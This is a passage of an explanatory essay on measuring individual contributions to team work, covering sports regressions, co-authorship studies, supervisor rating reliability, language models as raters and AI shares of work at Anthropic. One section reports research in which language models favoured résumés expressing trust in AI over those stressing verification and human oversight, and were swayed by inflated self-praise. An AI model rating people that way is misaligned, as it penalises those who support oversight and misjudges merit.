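Team sports come closer to meeting these conditions than most offices do, because coaches substitute players many times in a game and leagues record every point. A player's raw plus-minus is the points the team scores minus the points it concedes while that player is on the field or court. This overstates the contribution of an average player who plays mostly alongside a star. Adjusted plus-minus uses the regression to estimate an effect for every player on both teams, treating each stretch of play between substitutions as one observation.

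Suppose a basketball lineup outscores its opponents by 6 points per hundred possessions, but by only 2 after one player is replaced. If the opponents are equally strong in both periods, the original player is worth 4 points more than the replacement. Bonhomme notes that one such swap shows the difference between two players but not the value of either. The 4-point difference also holds generally only if it would be the same with any other four teammates. Müller and Upmann cite evidence from team sports that some positions and pairs of players complement each other more than others, so the difference would often change with different teammates.

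Substitutions are not random. Coaches on both teams rest their starters once a game is decided, so reserves play many of their minutes in unusual conditions. The regression can adjust for who the opponents are, but not directly for how hard they are trying.

### What supervisors infer from absences

Supervisors at the Midwestern manufacturer mentioned earlier seem to make a similar comparison informally. In *How do managers evaluate individual contributions to team production?*, Uribe, Carnahan and colleagues (2022) measured how each worker's presence covaried with the team's productivity at that firm, and compared this with a supervisor's annual rating of the worker. Workers whose presence went with higher output received higher ratings. The relationship was stronger for workers whom supervisors had more chances to see in different teams, and for those with more authority to direct the work.

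The covariance between a worker's presence and output can mislead as a score because it depends partly on how often the worker is present. If a worker is present on a fraction p of days, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap between average output with and without that worker. For a gap of 10 units, it is 2.5 for a worker present half the time and 0.9 for one present nine days in ten. A firm comparing workers would do better to report the gap with its margin of error.

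Needham reports that Uribe described the supervisors' judgments as "pretty accurate", and the researchers found no difference in accuracy by race or gender. Accuracy here means agreement with the presence-based measure, which can itself be wrong. If a worker's usual stand-in is very good, the team will do almost as well without that worker, and both the measure and the supervisor may underrate the worker.

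The agreement also doesn't prove that supervisors learn from absences. Supervisors watch people work, and a worker who keeps the line moving would raise output and impress them directly. The result for rotation fits Uribe and colleagues' theory that supervisors rely on such comparisons, but it may instead arise because rotation gives the researchers more comparisons too. That makes their measure less noisy, so it should agree more closely with any sensible rating. The finding is still useful to a firm that wants to check its ratings, because a large disagreement between the ratings and the researchers' measure would be worth investigating.

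### Complementarity among economists and inventors

Bonhomme applied the regression to articles that economists published between 1995 and 1999, using journal quality to measure output. To have enough observations of each person, he kept only authors with at least five articles, about 6,500 of 62,600. Differences between authors explained 33% of the variance in quality among solo articles, 19% among articles with two authors and 14% among those with three. The tendency of strong authors to work together explained another 17% for two authors and 20% for three. At least half of the variance in each group came from other factors.

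Noise makes people look more different than they are. Before Bonhomme corrected for it, the regression overstated the variance due to differences between authors by about a third for solo articles and by about 90% for articles with three authors. A ranking without this correction would therefore tend to put people with few articles and unusual luck at the top and bottom.

Each person's term in the equation measures how much output would fall if someone with a fixed effect of zero replaced them. For two authors, the scaling factor λ was 0.67, so two people who would each produce 1 alone produce 1.34 together, and each person's term is 0.67. If one leaves and nobody replaces them, the other still produces 1, so the loss is only 0.34. Reading the terms as leave-one-out contributions therefore overstates those contributions.

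To allow for complementarity, Bonhomme sorted authors into four types, which are statistical groups inferred from the record, and estimated the average output of every pair of types. The top type produces far more than the others when working alone. The table shows pairs from the top two types, for economists and for inventors of computing and communications patents. He measured the inventors' output by citations.

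| Pair | Economists | Inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Two second-tier members | 3.8 | 27.3 |
| One second-tier, one top-tier | 10.1 | 53.3 |
| Two top-tier members | 23.3 | 113.0 |

Replacing a second-tier economist with a top-tier one adds 6.3 if the co-author is second-tier and 13.2 if the co-author is top-tier. For inventors, the same change adds 26 and 60, respectively. A single fixed effect for the top-tier person would blend these figures and could change when that person found new collaborators.

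These interactions account for only 1.5% to 2.5% of the variance among economists' two-author articles and 5% to 8% among two-inventor patents. An additive model can thus fit a large dataset quite well and still be badly wrong about particular partnerships. The evidence for inventors is less secure than the table suggests, because the share due to interactions fell below 1% when Bonhomme also modeled how inventors form teams. However, the types he estimated from 1990s data still predicted which pairs would do best between 2000 and 2005, although the differences between types had shrunk.

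Ahmadpoor and Jones had already combined fixed effects with a nonlinear model in a 2019 study of research and patenting. Bonhomme suggests borrowing from their approach to handle larger teams, by means of a function with constant elasticity of substitution. For two members with abilities a and b, a simple version is

M = [(aʳ + bʳ)/2]^(1/r)

where r controls how much the weaker member holds the team back. For abilities of 2 and 8, M is 5 when r is 1, 4 as r approaches 0, and 3.2 when r is −1. Researchers can estimate r from the data instead of choosing between adding and multiplying in advance, but the formula still assumes that the same r applies to every team.

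### Assigning people to teams at random

An experimenter can remove the problem of assignment by deciding who works with whom. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, first tested people individually on memory, pattern recognition and a search for the maximum of an unknown function. Participants then came to a laboratory and drew balls from bags to form groups of three, each with one member from the most skilled third of the session, one from the middle third and one from the least skilled. The final sample was 255 people in 343 groups, and each person worked in up to four groups.

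Weidmann and Deming predicted each group's score from its members' individual scores. They then credited each person with the average amount by which that person's groups beat the prediction. A person one standard deviation above average on this index raised a group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as an equivalent difference in skill at the task. When they simulated random allocations with no such effect, only 2.6% produced an estimate that large.

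The index leaves out skill on purpose, because a chess grandmaster would improve a chess team without necessarily being what Weidmann and Deming call a "team player". When they dropped the adjustment for skill, the effect rose to 0.24, which is closer to what a contribution score should measure. The index had almost no correlation with IQ (0.05) and a modest one with a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes (0.16). A firm that tested applicants only individually would therefore miss part of what they bring to a team.

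The experiment gives much better evidence that such people exist than it does about which individuals they are. In the classical model of reliability, an index based on m groups has reliability

σ²ᵦ / (σ²ᵦ + σ²/m)

where σᵦ is the true spread between people and σ is the spread due to everything else about a group. Weidmann and Deming estimate σᵦ at 0.129. If σ were 0.5, four groups would give a reliability of only 0.21, and a reliability of 0.8 would take about 60 groups per person. Few employees join 60 different teams in a career, let alone by lottery.

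Weidmann and Deming also checked whether the index predicted success on a new code-breaking task, which 85 groups attempted. Groups with a higher average index did 0.145 standard deviations better, but this difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.185). The evidence was stronger that groups with at least one member far above average did better (p = 0.041), though this was one of several comparisons. The index also drew on the same groups' results on other tasks in that session, so getting on well that day could have raised both a group's average index and its code-breaking score.

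Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) have since extended the method to managers. They randomly assigned each manager to several teams and controlled for individual skills. Employers could do something similar where people are interchangeable enough to rotate. But Lewontin's objection still applies, because the result only describes how people perform with the kind of teammates who took part.

### Colleagues who change how others work

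The experiment involved brief tasks among near-strangers. In a workplace, people also adjust their effort to the colleagues around them. *Peers at Work* (Mas and Moretti, 2006) measured this effect among supermarket cashiers. The study covered 394 cashiers in six stores, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009). For two years, scanners recorded how many items each cashier processed per second, so the researchers could observe individual output directly.

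Mas and Moretti compared changes in a cashier's speed over ten minutes with changes in the usual speed of the other cashiers on duty. When the average usual speed of those colleagues rose by 10%, the cashier worked 1.7% faster. They cite a laboratory experiment by Falk and Ichino that found a similar response of 1.4%.

The way shifts were scheduled makes this comparison fairly convincing. The chain fixed schedules two weeks ahead and did not try to put its fastest staff on the busiest shifts. Mas and Moretti confirmed that fast cashiers did not tend to arrive just before a rush. They also found that a cashier's current speed did not depend on which colleagues would be on duty ten minutes later. It might have if busy periods affected both who was on duty and how fast cashiers worked.

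Counting the items each cashier scans would miss some of what a fast cashier adds. Suppose six cashiers each scan 100 items in a given time, and one is replaced by somebody who scans 150 in the same time. Each of the other five now has colleagues who are 10% faster on average and, at Mas and Moretti's average rate, scans 1.7 more items. The store gains 50 items at the new cashier's register and 8.5 at the others, so the count credits about a seventh of the gain to the other cashiers. A regression of the whole store's output on who was present would include that share in the new cashier's estimated contribution.

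Slower cashiers responded most to fast colleagues, so a fast cashier adds more to a shift of slower cashiers. The additive model could accommodate these spillovers, by giving fast cashiers larger effects, only if everybody responded equally. Cashiers sped up when a fast colleague could see them, but not when they could see the colleague without being seen, which Mas and Moretti attribute to social pressure. The same person, working at the same speed, could therefore have a larger or smaller effect on the store depending on which register a manager assigned.

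Mas and Moretti's results also imply the opposite of Bonhomme's about who should work together. The cashiers' combined output would be highest if every shift mixed fast and slow staff, and Mas and Moretti calculated that the best mix would save the chain about 124,000 hours of work a year. Bonhomme's estimates imply that top economists should write with one another. A form of regression that suits one kind of work may therefore not suit another.

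### Eigenvalue productivity

Müller and Upmann's eigenvalue productivity requires a matrix P whose entries measure how much each member contributes to the productivity of each other member. The scores are the vector x that solves

Px = μx

where μ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. A member scores highly by having strong productive links with teammates who also score highly. Google's PageRank uses the same idea to rank web pages by the links between them.

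In the Shapley example, the pairs formed by engineer A, reviewer B and AI agent C generated surpluses of 20 for AB, 40 for AC and 10 for BC. With these numbers as the matrix and zeros on the diagonal, eigenvalue productivity gives relative scores of 39.5% for A, 23.6% for B and 36.9% for C. Splitting each surplus equally would give 42.9%, 21.4% and 35.7%. Eigenvalue productivity moves some credit from A to B and C because both work with a highly productive partner.

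Müller and Upmann prove that the scores exist, are unique and give nothing to a member who contributes nothing. Unlike a related measure called CoScore, the scores do not require solo projects, so the method can apply to team sports. But firms rarely have a ready-made matrix of pairwise effects. They would usually have to estimate it from the same records of changing teams, with the same problems of rotation and assignment. Müller and Upmann acknowledge that the scores are only as good as the data behind the matrix. The method also assumes that a team's productivity breaks down into pairs, which excludes any surplus that appears only when three or more people work together.

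### Average effects and single projects

These methods are most useful for questions about averages. With enough rotation and fair assignment, a firm can estimate whether teams usually do better with a certain person or whether strong staff should work together. If it also assigns an AI tool at random, it can estimate whether the tool helps. These estimates require many teams and apply to similar teams in future.

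Dividing a bonus for one finished project requires an estimate of each person's contribution to that project, which fixed effects don't provide. For two-author articles in Bonhomme's data, factors other than the authors' general ability had a standard deviation of about 9, while the average quality score was about 7. Even a perfect estimate of both authors' effects would leave most of a particular article's result unexplained. The estimate would also be the same whether an author had the decisive idea for that article or spent those months on something else, so a firm that divided the bonus by fixed effects would largely be paying people for their record on other projects.

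## Performance ratings by managers and by language models

A manager who followed a project may know who had the decisive idea, which a regression on past teams cannot show. Most employers therefore rely on managers' ratings, often a number from 1 to 5 with a few written comments. Developers train automated scoring systems to reproduce these ratings, and researchers check new scores against the same ratings. If the ratings contain a systematic error, a system that copies the error will look accurate.

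### Where differences between ratings come from

When several managers each rate several employees, psychologists describe the rating that manager r gives employee p as

Xₚᵣ = μ + Pₚ + Rᵣ + Iₚᵣ + eₚᵣ

μ is the average rating, and P is how far above or below it managers in general would place this employee. R is the manager's general leniency or severity, and I is this manager's particular opinion of this employee, beyond what other managers think. The random error e covers everything else, such as a bad mood on the day. If the components are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings. When each manager rates different employees, the reliability of a single rating is P's share of that total.

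With only one rating per employee, nobody can tell these components apart, because a 4 out of 5 may come from a good employee or a lenient manager. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) used two datasets, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in one dataset and 53% in the other. The managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%.

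This analysis included no separate measure of output, so "performance" means whatever the raters agreed on. Raters may also disagree for good reasons, such as when a boss sees the results a manager delivers and a subordinate sees how the manager treats staff. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) tested for such differences with ratings of 2,350 and 22,420 managers. It attributed 55% of the variance to individual raters and 22% to viewpoints shared by raters at the same level, such as two bosses. Only about 4% reflected general performance that all the raters agreed on, and another 7% reflected particular aspects of performance.

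Scullen and colleagues had attributed only about 8% of the variance in ratings to shared viewpoints, a figure that Hoffman and colleagues blame on a bias in the earlier statistical model. But the share of variance common to more than one rater is nearly the same in both analyses, at 31% in the first and 32% in the second. The difference is in how that shared variance is divided between performance and viewpoint. In both analyses, more than half of the total variance is specific to individual raters.

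Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2022) analyzed supervisors' ratings separately in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. In two British samples, of 392 and 342 managers, general differences between the people rated explained more than 27% of the variance, and rater effects explained more than 49%. In the first sample, reliability ranged from .29 to .50, depending on how many items and supervisors went into the score.

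These figures treat all disagreement between supervisors as error. Jackson and colleagues also considered how reliability would change if some of it were informative, for instance because one supervisor knows an employee's work with clients and another knows their work in logistics. They borrowed an estimate from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do several exercises. About 34% to 38% of the variance in those ratings reflects differences that assessors see in a candidate's performance from one exercise to another. If a third of the supervisors' rater variance were similarly informative, a reliability of .50 would rise to about .66. That third is a guess, however, because the data did not record which parts of the job each supervisor had seen.

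### How closely two supervisors agree

Most studies correlate two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. For many years the usual estimate of this correlation was .52, from a 1996 meta-analysis of 40 studies. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found a higher average of .65, with .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for other jobs. Managers produce most of their results through other people, so we would expect the lower figure if joint work is harder to judge. But managerial jobs differ from others in many ways, so the comparison does not establish that joint work causes the difference.

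Part of the low agreement in older research comes from how researchers chose the raters. Some studies paired an employee's direct supervisor with a more senior manager, who may rarely have seen the employee work. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) covers only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee, and reports an average interrater reliability of .65. Jackson and colleagues cite provisional estimates of about .80 for occupations, such as healthcare, in which two raters watch the same person at the same time. Few supervisors can observe an employee together, and those who do may miss the same things.

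Agreement is also lower when ratings have consequences. In the samples that Speer and colleagues analyzed, it was .67 for ratings collected for research and .60 for ratings that employers used. A 2019 meta-analysis of 224 samples found a larger gap, with .61 for research and .45 for administrative purposes such as pay and promotion. One explanation is that supervisors who set pay may also want to motivate someone or avoid an argument. Ratings that a firm uses to divide a bonus may therefore be less reliable than estimates from research studies suggest.

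### What this means for one employee

If ratings have reliability r, the standard error of one rating is √(1 − r) standard deviations. The standard error is 0.66 standard deviations at a reliability of .57 and 0.74 at .45. On a five-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, these errors are 0.5 and 0.6 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of ratings differ from the true score by more than one standard error.

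Rankings are even less secure, because both employees' ratings contain error. Suppose two employees have different supervisors and their ratings differ by d standard deviations. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, the probability that the lower-rated employee is really the better one is

Φ(−d √[r / (2(1 − r))])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Reliability | Standard error | Wrong order at a gap of 0.25 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
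|---|---|---|---|---|
| .45 (administrative ratings) | 0.74 | 44% | 37% | 26% |
| .57 (managerial jobs) | 0.66 | 42% | 34% | 21% |
| .68 (other jobs) | 0.57 | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| .80 (raters watching together) | 0.45 | 36% | 24% | 8% |

In a group of ten people, neighbours near the middle of the ranking typically differ by about 0.25 standard deviations. At a reliability of .57, a ranking would put two such neighbours in the wrong order 42% of the time, only a little better than a coin toss. Two managers a full standard deviation apart would still have a one-in-five chance of being ranked in the wrong order. If one supervisor rates both employees, the supervisor's general leniency cancels out and the ranking improves, but any favouritism towards one of them remains.

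Averaging ratings from more supervisors increases reliability. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / [1 + (k − 1)r], so reaching .80 takes about three supervisors when r is .57 and five when r is .45. Few employees have five supervisors who know their work. The formula also treats the average rating from a large number of similar supervisors as correct, so it does not count mistakes they all make.

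### Ratings of people who work together

Supervisors often let their general impression of someone colour their judgment of every aspect of that person's work, which psychologists call a halo effect. In the larger of Hoffman and colleagues' two samples, one rater's scores for the same person on two different aspects of performance had an average correlation of .81, while two raters' scores for that person on the same aspect had a correlation of only .21. Some of the .81 correlation may be accurate, since capable people tend to be good at several things. But these results suggest that adding "contribution to the team" to a rating form would mostly record the rater's overall impression again.

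A supervisor's general impression of a team member may come from the team's result. A supervisor who has just seen a product launch succeed may rate everyone on the project more highly, including someone who did little. Suppose 40% of the variance in ratings reflects each employee's own contribution, 20% reflects the team's success, and 40% is noise specific to one supervisor. Two supervisors' ratings would then have a correlation of .60, because both sets of ratings reflect the employee's contribution and the team's success. A researcher who attributed all of this agreement to individual contributions would overestimate how much the ratings reflect them. The error would cancel when a firm compared members of one team, but comparisons across teams would penalize good people on failed projects.

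There is little direct evidence on interdependence. Ilgen, Mitchell and Frederickson, in *Poor Performers*, found that supervisors' responses to subordinates depended on both the subordinate's performance and how interdependent the work was. The manufacturing supervisors discussed earlier gave higher ratings to workers whose presence was associated with higher team output, so a team's success need not completely hide individual differences.

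Researchers can check ratings against true output only when they can observe what each person produced. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Each supervisor learned how many images a worker had typed correctly on one random page, as well as the average and spread of all workers' results. The supervisor then rated the worker from 0 to 100, with instructions that the rating should reflect the worker's result on all ten pages.

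On average, supervisors used this information sensibly. A worker with three correct answers out of ten on the sampled page received a rating of about 36, close to the best available estimate. When the rating determined the worker's bonus, the rating for the same result rose to about 45. Individual supervisors varied widely, and the page result and the bonus together explained only 27% of the variance in their ratings. Supervisors who saw the same page result had otherwise similar information, so differences in viewpoint cannot explain this spread.

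### Language models as raters

Managers already use language models for appraisals. Of 1,000 managers the company Headway surveyed, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* (2026). A firm could go further and let a model choose the rating.

Rilke and Sliwka gave the information from the typing experiment to OpenAI's model GPT-5-mini. It rated the worker with three correct answers at about 36 whether or not a bonus was at stake, and the result on the sampled page explained 99% of the variance in its ratings. After allowing for luck in which page was sampled, its average error was about 9 points smaller than the human supervisors' without a bonus and 13 points smaller with one. The model had a count of one person's output and the average and spread for everyone else. No one has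 these figures for members of a team with a joint output.

The same model did much worse at rating the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. Rilke and Sliwka told it to give the lowest of five ratings to the worst 20%, but it gave that rating to only 0.2% of the executives. When it rated them in groups of five, the figure rose to 0.8%. Human managers also avoid the bottom of the scale, and Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn this reluctance from what people write. Rating chief executives is closer to the problem of scoring contributions, because a company's results are the joint output of everyone who works there.

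A third test used job applications that GPT-5-mini had written at five levels of quality. When it rated them in groups of five and was told to use each rating equally often, it came close to doing so. Rating in groups also brought its scores closer to the intended quality. However, because the model wrote the applications, this agreement partly measures whether it can recognize its own idea of a weak application.

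*From Text to Insight* (2026) compares ratings of 744 pieces of written work by language models and human evaluators with the consensus of outside experts. The best models' ratings correlated at .62 with that consensus, compared with .50 for the pooled ratings of the human evaluators. Newer models were also less prone to halo effects than GPT-4. This is fairly strong evidence that models can judge a finished text at least as well as ordinary evaluators, but a score for the text does not show who improved it.

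Models can also score conversations. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) compared a model's ratings with experts' ratings of how well people handled conflict and managed projects in conversation. The model agreed with an expert about as well as two experts agreed with each other. This is a modest standard because, even after several rounds of training, agreement between experts was only moderate, between .45 and .64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

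Agreement also depends on the trait being rated. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and language models rated 300 samples of AI models' behaviour. Their ratings correlated at .60 for how guarded the behaviour was but only .14 for how deferential it was. A firm that rates AI agents on teamwork should not assume that good agreement on one trait extends to the others.

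Language models' ratings can also vary between repetitions and between models. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports how nine models rated answers to ten job-interview questions, with each rating repeated up to 50 times. Reliability across repetitions ranged from .16 to .85, depending on the model. Of 4,600 ratings, 77% were "Leaning Hire" and none were "No Hire". The correlation between the rankings by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro, two versions from the same company, was only .25. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because all ten answers came from a popular collection of good examples, and even small inconsistencies produce low reliability when answers differ little in quality.

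A firm can average many runs of one model to reduce random variation, but the model's systematic preferences remain. In the rating equation, these preferences have the same role as an individual manager's opinions. A firm with 200 managers has 200 sets of preferences, and an employee who changes departments is no longer rated by the old manager's. If a single model rates everybody, it applies the same scale to all employees, but an employee it underrates will be underrated in every department.

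### Self-promotion and wording

Most performance reviews include the employee's own account of the year, so a model that takes boasts at face value will reward people for boasting. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) describes a test in which a model reviewed a scientific paper five times as written and five times with exaggerated praise added to its key sections. The praise raised the scores, although the research had not changed. In a separate example, the model based its answers mostly on the abstract even when it had access to more of the paper. The experiment was small and models have since improved, but an employee's summary of a project is much easier to embellish than the project itself.

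Models may also judge people on attitudes that have little to do with merit. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the opening paragraph of 566 résumés to express different attitudes to AI while keeping the qualifications the same. Seven models then chose between pairs of versions. The version that expressed trust in AI beat the one that stressed verification and human oversight by 42 to 81 percentage points, depending on the model. In most cases, even a version that did not mention AI beat the one that stressed verification and oversight.

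The margins are large partly because the résumés were otherwise identical, so a slight preference could decide every comparison. When Mao and colleagues compared candidates with different qualifications, the preference had a limited effect relative to those differences. They also reduced it by instructing the model to separate merit from attitude. The study was about hiring, but the same preference could matter in appraisals of people who work with AI. An employee who writes "I checked the assistant's figures before we sent them" is describing a real contribution in the kind of language that these models rated lower.

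It is less certain whether models favour text they wrote themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used 2,245 résumés written by people and reports that models favour their own versions of them. If this applied to appraisals, employees could gain by finding out which model their employer uses and having it write their self-reviews. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduces four well-known studies of such favouritism and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the evaluating models' uncertainty. A model that cannot identify the better of two answers will make mistakes, and some of these will favour its own text by chance. Half of the original results were no longer statistically significant after a correction for this, although some evidence of favouritism remained.

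### Why agreement with managers is not enough

A company that sells an automated rating system will probably report how well its scores agree with managers' ratings. Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer (2024), in *Taking It Easy*, measured this agreement for GPT-4 on thousands of performance reviews from six datasets. The model read only the written comments and scored each employee's performance from 1 to 5. On average, its scores correlated at .84 with the scores of experts who read the same comments and at .61 with the managers' numerical ratings. The experts' scores correlated at .60 with the managers' ratings, so GPT-4 matched those ratings about as well as the experts did.

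The result is useful to a firm that wants to summarize thousands of comments, but it is weak evidence that the scores measure performance. The same manager wrote the comment and chose the number, often using the comment to justify the number. A manager who unfairly disliked an employee would probably show it in both, and a model that read the comment correctly would reproduce the unfair rating. Agreement with managers' numbers was also lower, at .49 and .44, in the two datasets from companies' actual annual reviews.

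Agreement between a model and managers can mislead even when the model doesn't read anything the managers wrote. Suppose 40% of the variance in managers' ratings reflects employees' contributions, 30% reflects how well they promote themselves, and 30% is noise. If these components are independent, three possible scoring systems would perform as follows.

| What the score captures | Correlation with managers' ratings | Correlation with contribution |
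|---|---|---|
| Contribution only | .63 | 1.00 |
| Self-promotion only | .55 | 0 |
| Both, in the same proportions as managers | .84 | .76 |

A firm that chose the system with the highest agreement would pick the one that copies the managers' mistake over the one that measures contribution perfectly. The perfect system and the worthless one would also have similar agreement, at .63 and .55. Averaging the ratings of many managers would remove the noise but not their shared bias toward people who promote themselves, so the system that copies the managers would agree perfectly with the average.

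Very high agreement with a single manager can be a warning that a model has picked up that manager's individual opinions. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at .65, a perfect measure of what supervisors agree on would correlate at √.65, or .81, with either supervisor's ratings. A model that Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer trained on numerical ratings and experts' readings of managers' comments had a correlation of .82 with managers' ratings in one dataset. Unless the model was an almost perfect measure or those managers were unusually reliable, it must have picked up some of their individual opinions from the comments.

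Outside experts are a better standard, because they don't know the employees and have no reason to favour them. Experts can grade a report that several people wrote together, but they can't tell from the text what it would have been like without one of its authors.

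## Separating a person's contribution from an AI assistant's

When a person works with an AI assistant, researchers often have more evidence than the finished text. The software may keep the whole conversation, and researchers can give similar tasks to people with and without the assistant. They use this evidence to measure three different things: the share of the final text or code that the assistant wrote, each party's influence on decisions during the conversation, and the assistant's causal effect on the result.

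### A short specification and a long program

Suppose an accountant asks an AI assistant for a program that matches supplier invoices to bank payments. The 60-word specification includes a rule that a payment up to 3% below the invoice still counts as a match, because banks deduct fees. The accountant learned this rule on the job. The assistant writes 980 lines of code and the accountant adds 20. The program saves the firm 100 hours of work a year.

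During the conversation, the accountant and the assistant agree on ten requirements for the program. The accountant states eight, one of them in answer to the assistant's question about duplicate invoices, and the assistant states the other two. If stating a requirement earns 1 point and prompting the other party to state one earns 0.5, the accountant scores 8 and the assistant 2.5.

Without the assistant, the accountant would have built a spreadsheet that saved 40 hours. Without the accountant, the assistant would have had only a request to match invoices with payments, and would have looked for identical amounts and saved 10 hours.

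| Measure | Accountant | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the final code | 2% | 98% |
| Share of influence on the requirements | 76% | 24% |
| Hours lost without this party, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |

All three rows are correct, but each depends on different things. If the assistant had written the same program in 480 lines, the accountant's share of the code would have doubled to 4% and the other rows would be unchanged. If the accountant had split the 3% rule into three requirements for three kinds of payment, their share of influence would have risen to 80%, although the program would be the same. The hours in the last row also depend on the baseline, which here assumes that neither party is replaced.

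### Share of the output

The AI company Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Such a percentage depends on what counts as code. When Anthropic published similar figures earlier that year, the news site The Decoder reported that Claude wrote over 80% of production code, and over 90% if the count included scripts and experiments. Programmers often run a script once and discard it, so counting scripts can raise the model's share even if the model writes no more of the product.

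Counting lines of code also leaves out direction, review and discarded work. If the model writes five versions of a function and an engineer picks the only one that will work with next year's data, the model gets credit for every line. Review adds no lines, but it has become the bottleneck for output at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic has separately measured one part of direction, choosing the next step, by comparing Claude's choices with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. A change like this could transform how research is done without changing the code share, which doesn't measure who chose the next step.

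The code share is also a weak indicator of productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that engineers whose tools write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate large amounts of low-value code. Anthropic reported in its filing that the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, which gives some support to the idea that the code itself has changed.

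Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has modeled what such increases imply. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each unit of code still needs as much other work as before, then even instantaneous coding could only double their output of code. A 45-fold increase therefore means that each line now gets far less human attention, or that much of the new code is of a kind engineers would not previously have bothered to write. Kwa's conclusions about productivity depend on further assumptions, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

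Measuring a person's contribution by how many words they changed in an AI draft would give them more credit when the assistant had done worse work. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 novices to produce audio descriptions, which narrate the visual content of videos for blind people. The novices wrote some descriptions from scratch and edited AI drafts of higher and lower quality. They deleted and rewrote more of the lower-quality drafts.

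Editors also moved descriptions so that they did not clash with dialogue, which comparing texts would not show. Do and colleagues therefore built an index that covers timing, playback and voice as well as wording. It still doesn't distinguish between an editor who checked a sentence and left it alone and one who never noticed a mistake in it. The novices missed some subtle inaccuracies, and the existing wording influenced their edits.

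### Share of the work that a model leads

Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at the figure:

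1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July.
2. It organised these into 542 categories at different levels of detail, of which 378 were at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved.
4. A separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

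At AL3, people and the model collaborate. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, the model can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. AL3 was still much more common than AL4.

The 26% is the share of work above a cutoff, and that share can change much faster than the model's part in the work. Suppose a model does 45% of every task in February and 55% in August, and "leading" means doing more than half. The share of tasks it leads would rise from 0% to 100%. Similarly, much of the rise at Anthropic could have come from tasks that were already close to AL4 in February.

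Leading a task is also different from being responsible for its value. The accountant's program would probably count as AI-led, since the assistant did most of the work from a short prompt. But without the accountant, the firm would have saved only 10 of the 100 hours.

Using one model to investigate and another to grade partly guards against a model approving its own conclusions. But both were versions of Claude and may share tendencies, such as overlooking directions that a manager gave in person. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, Park (2026) says that outsiders would need a common method, and a third party or another company's model to check the grader. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

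Asking staff would be a useful check on the grader, but staff can be wrong too. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's survey of employees about their use of its models provided little evidence about risk. Its objections included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately.

### How much faster progress became

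A company that wants to know whether AI is speeding up its research needs to compare rates of progress rather than shares of work. METR attempted this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff examined internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica,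 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

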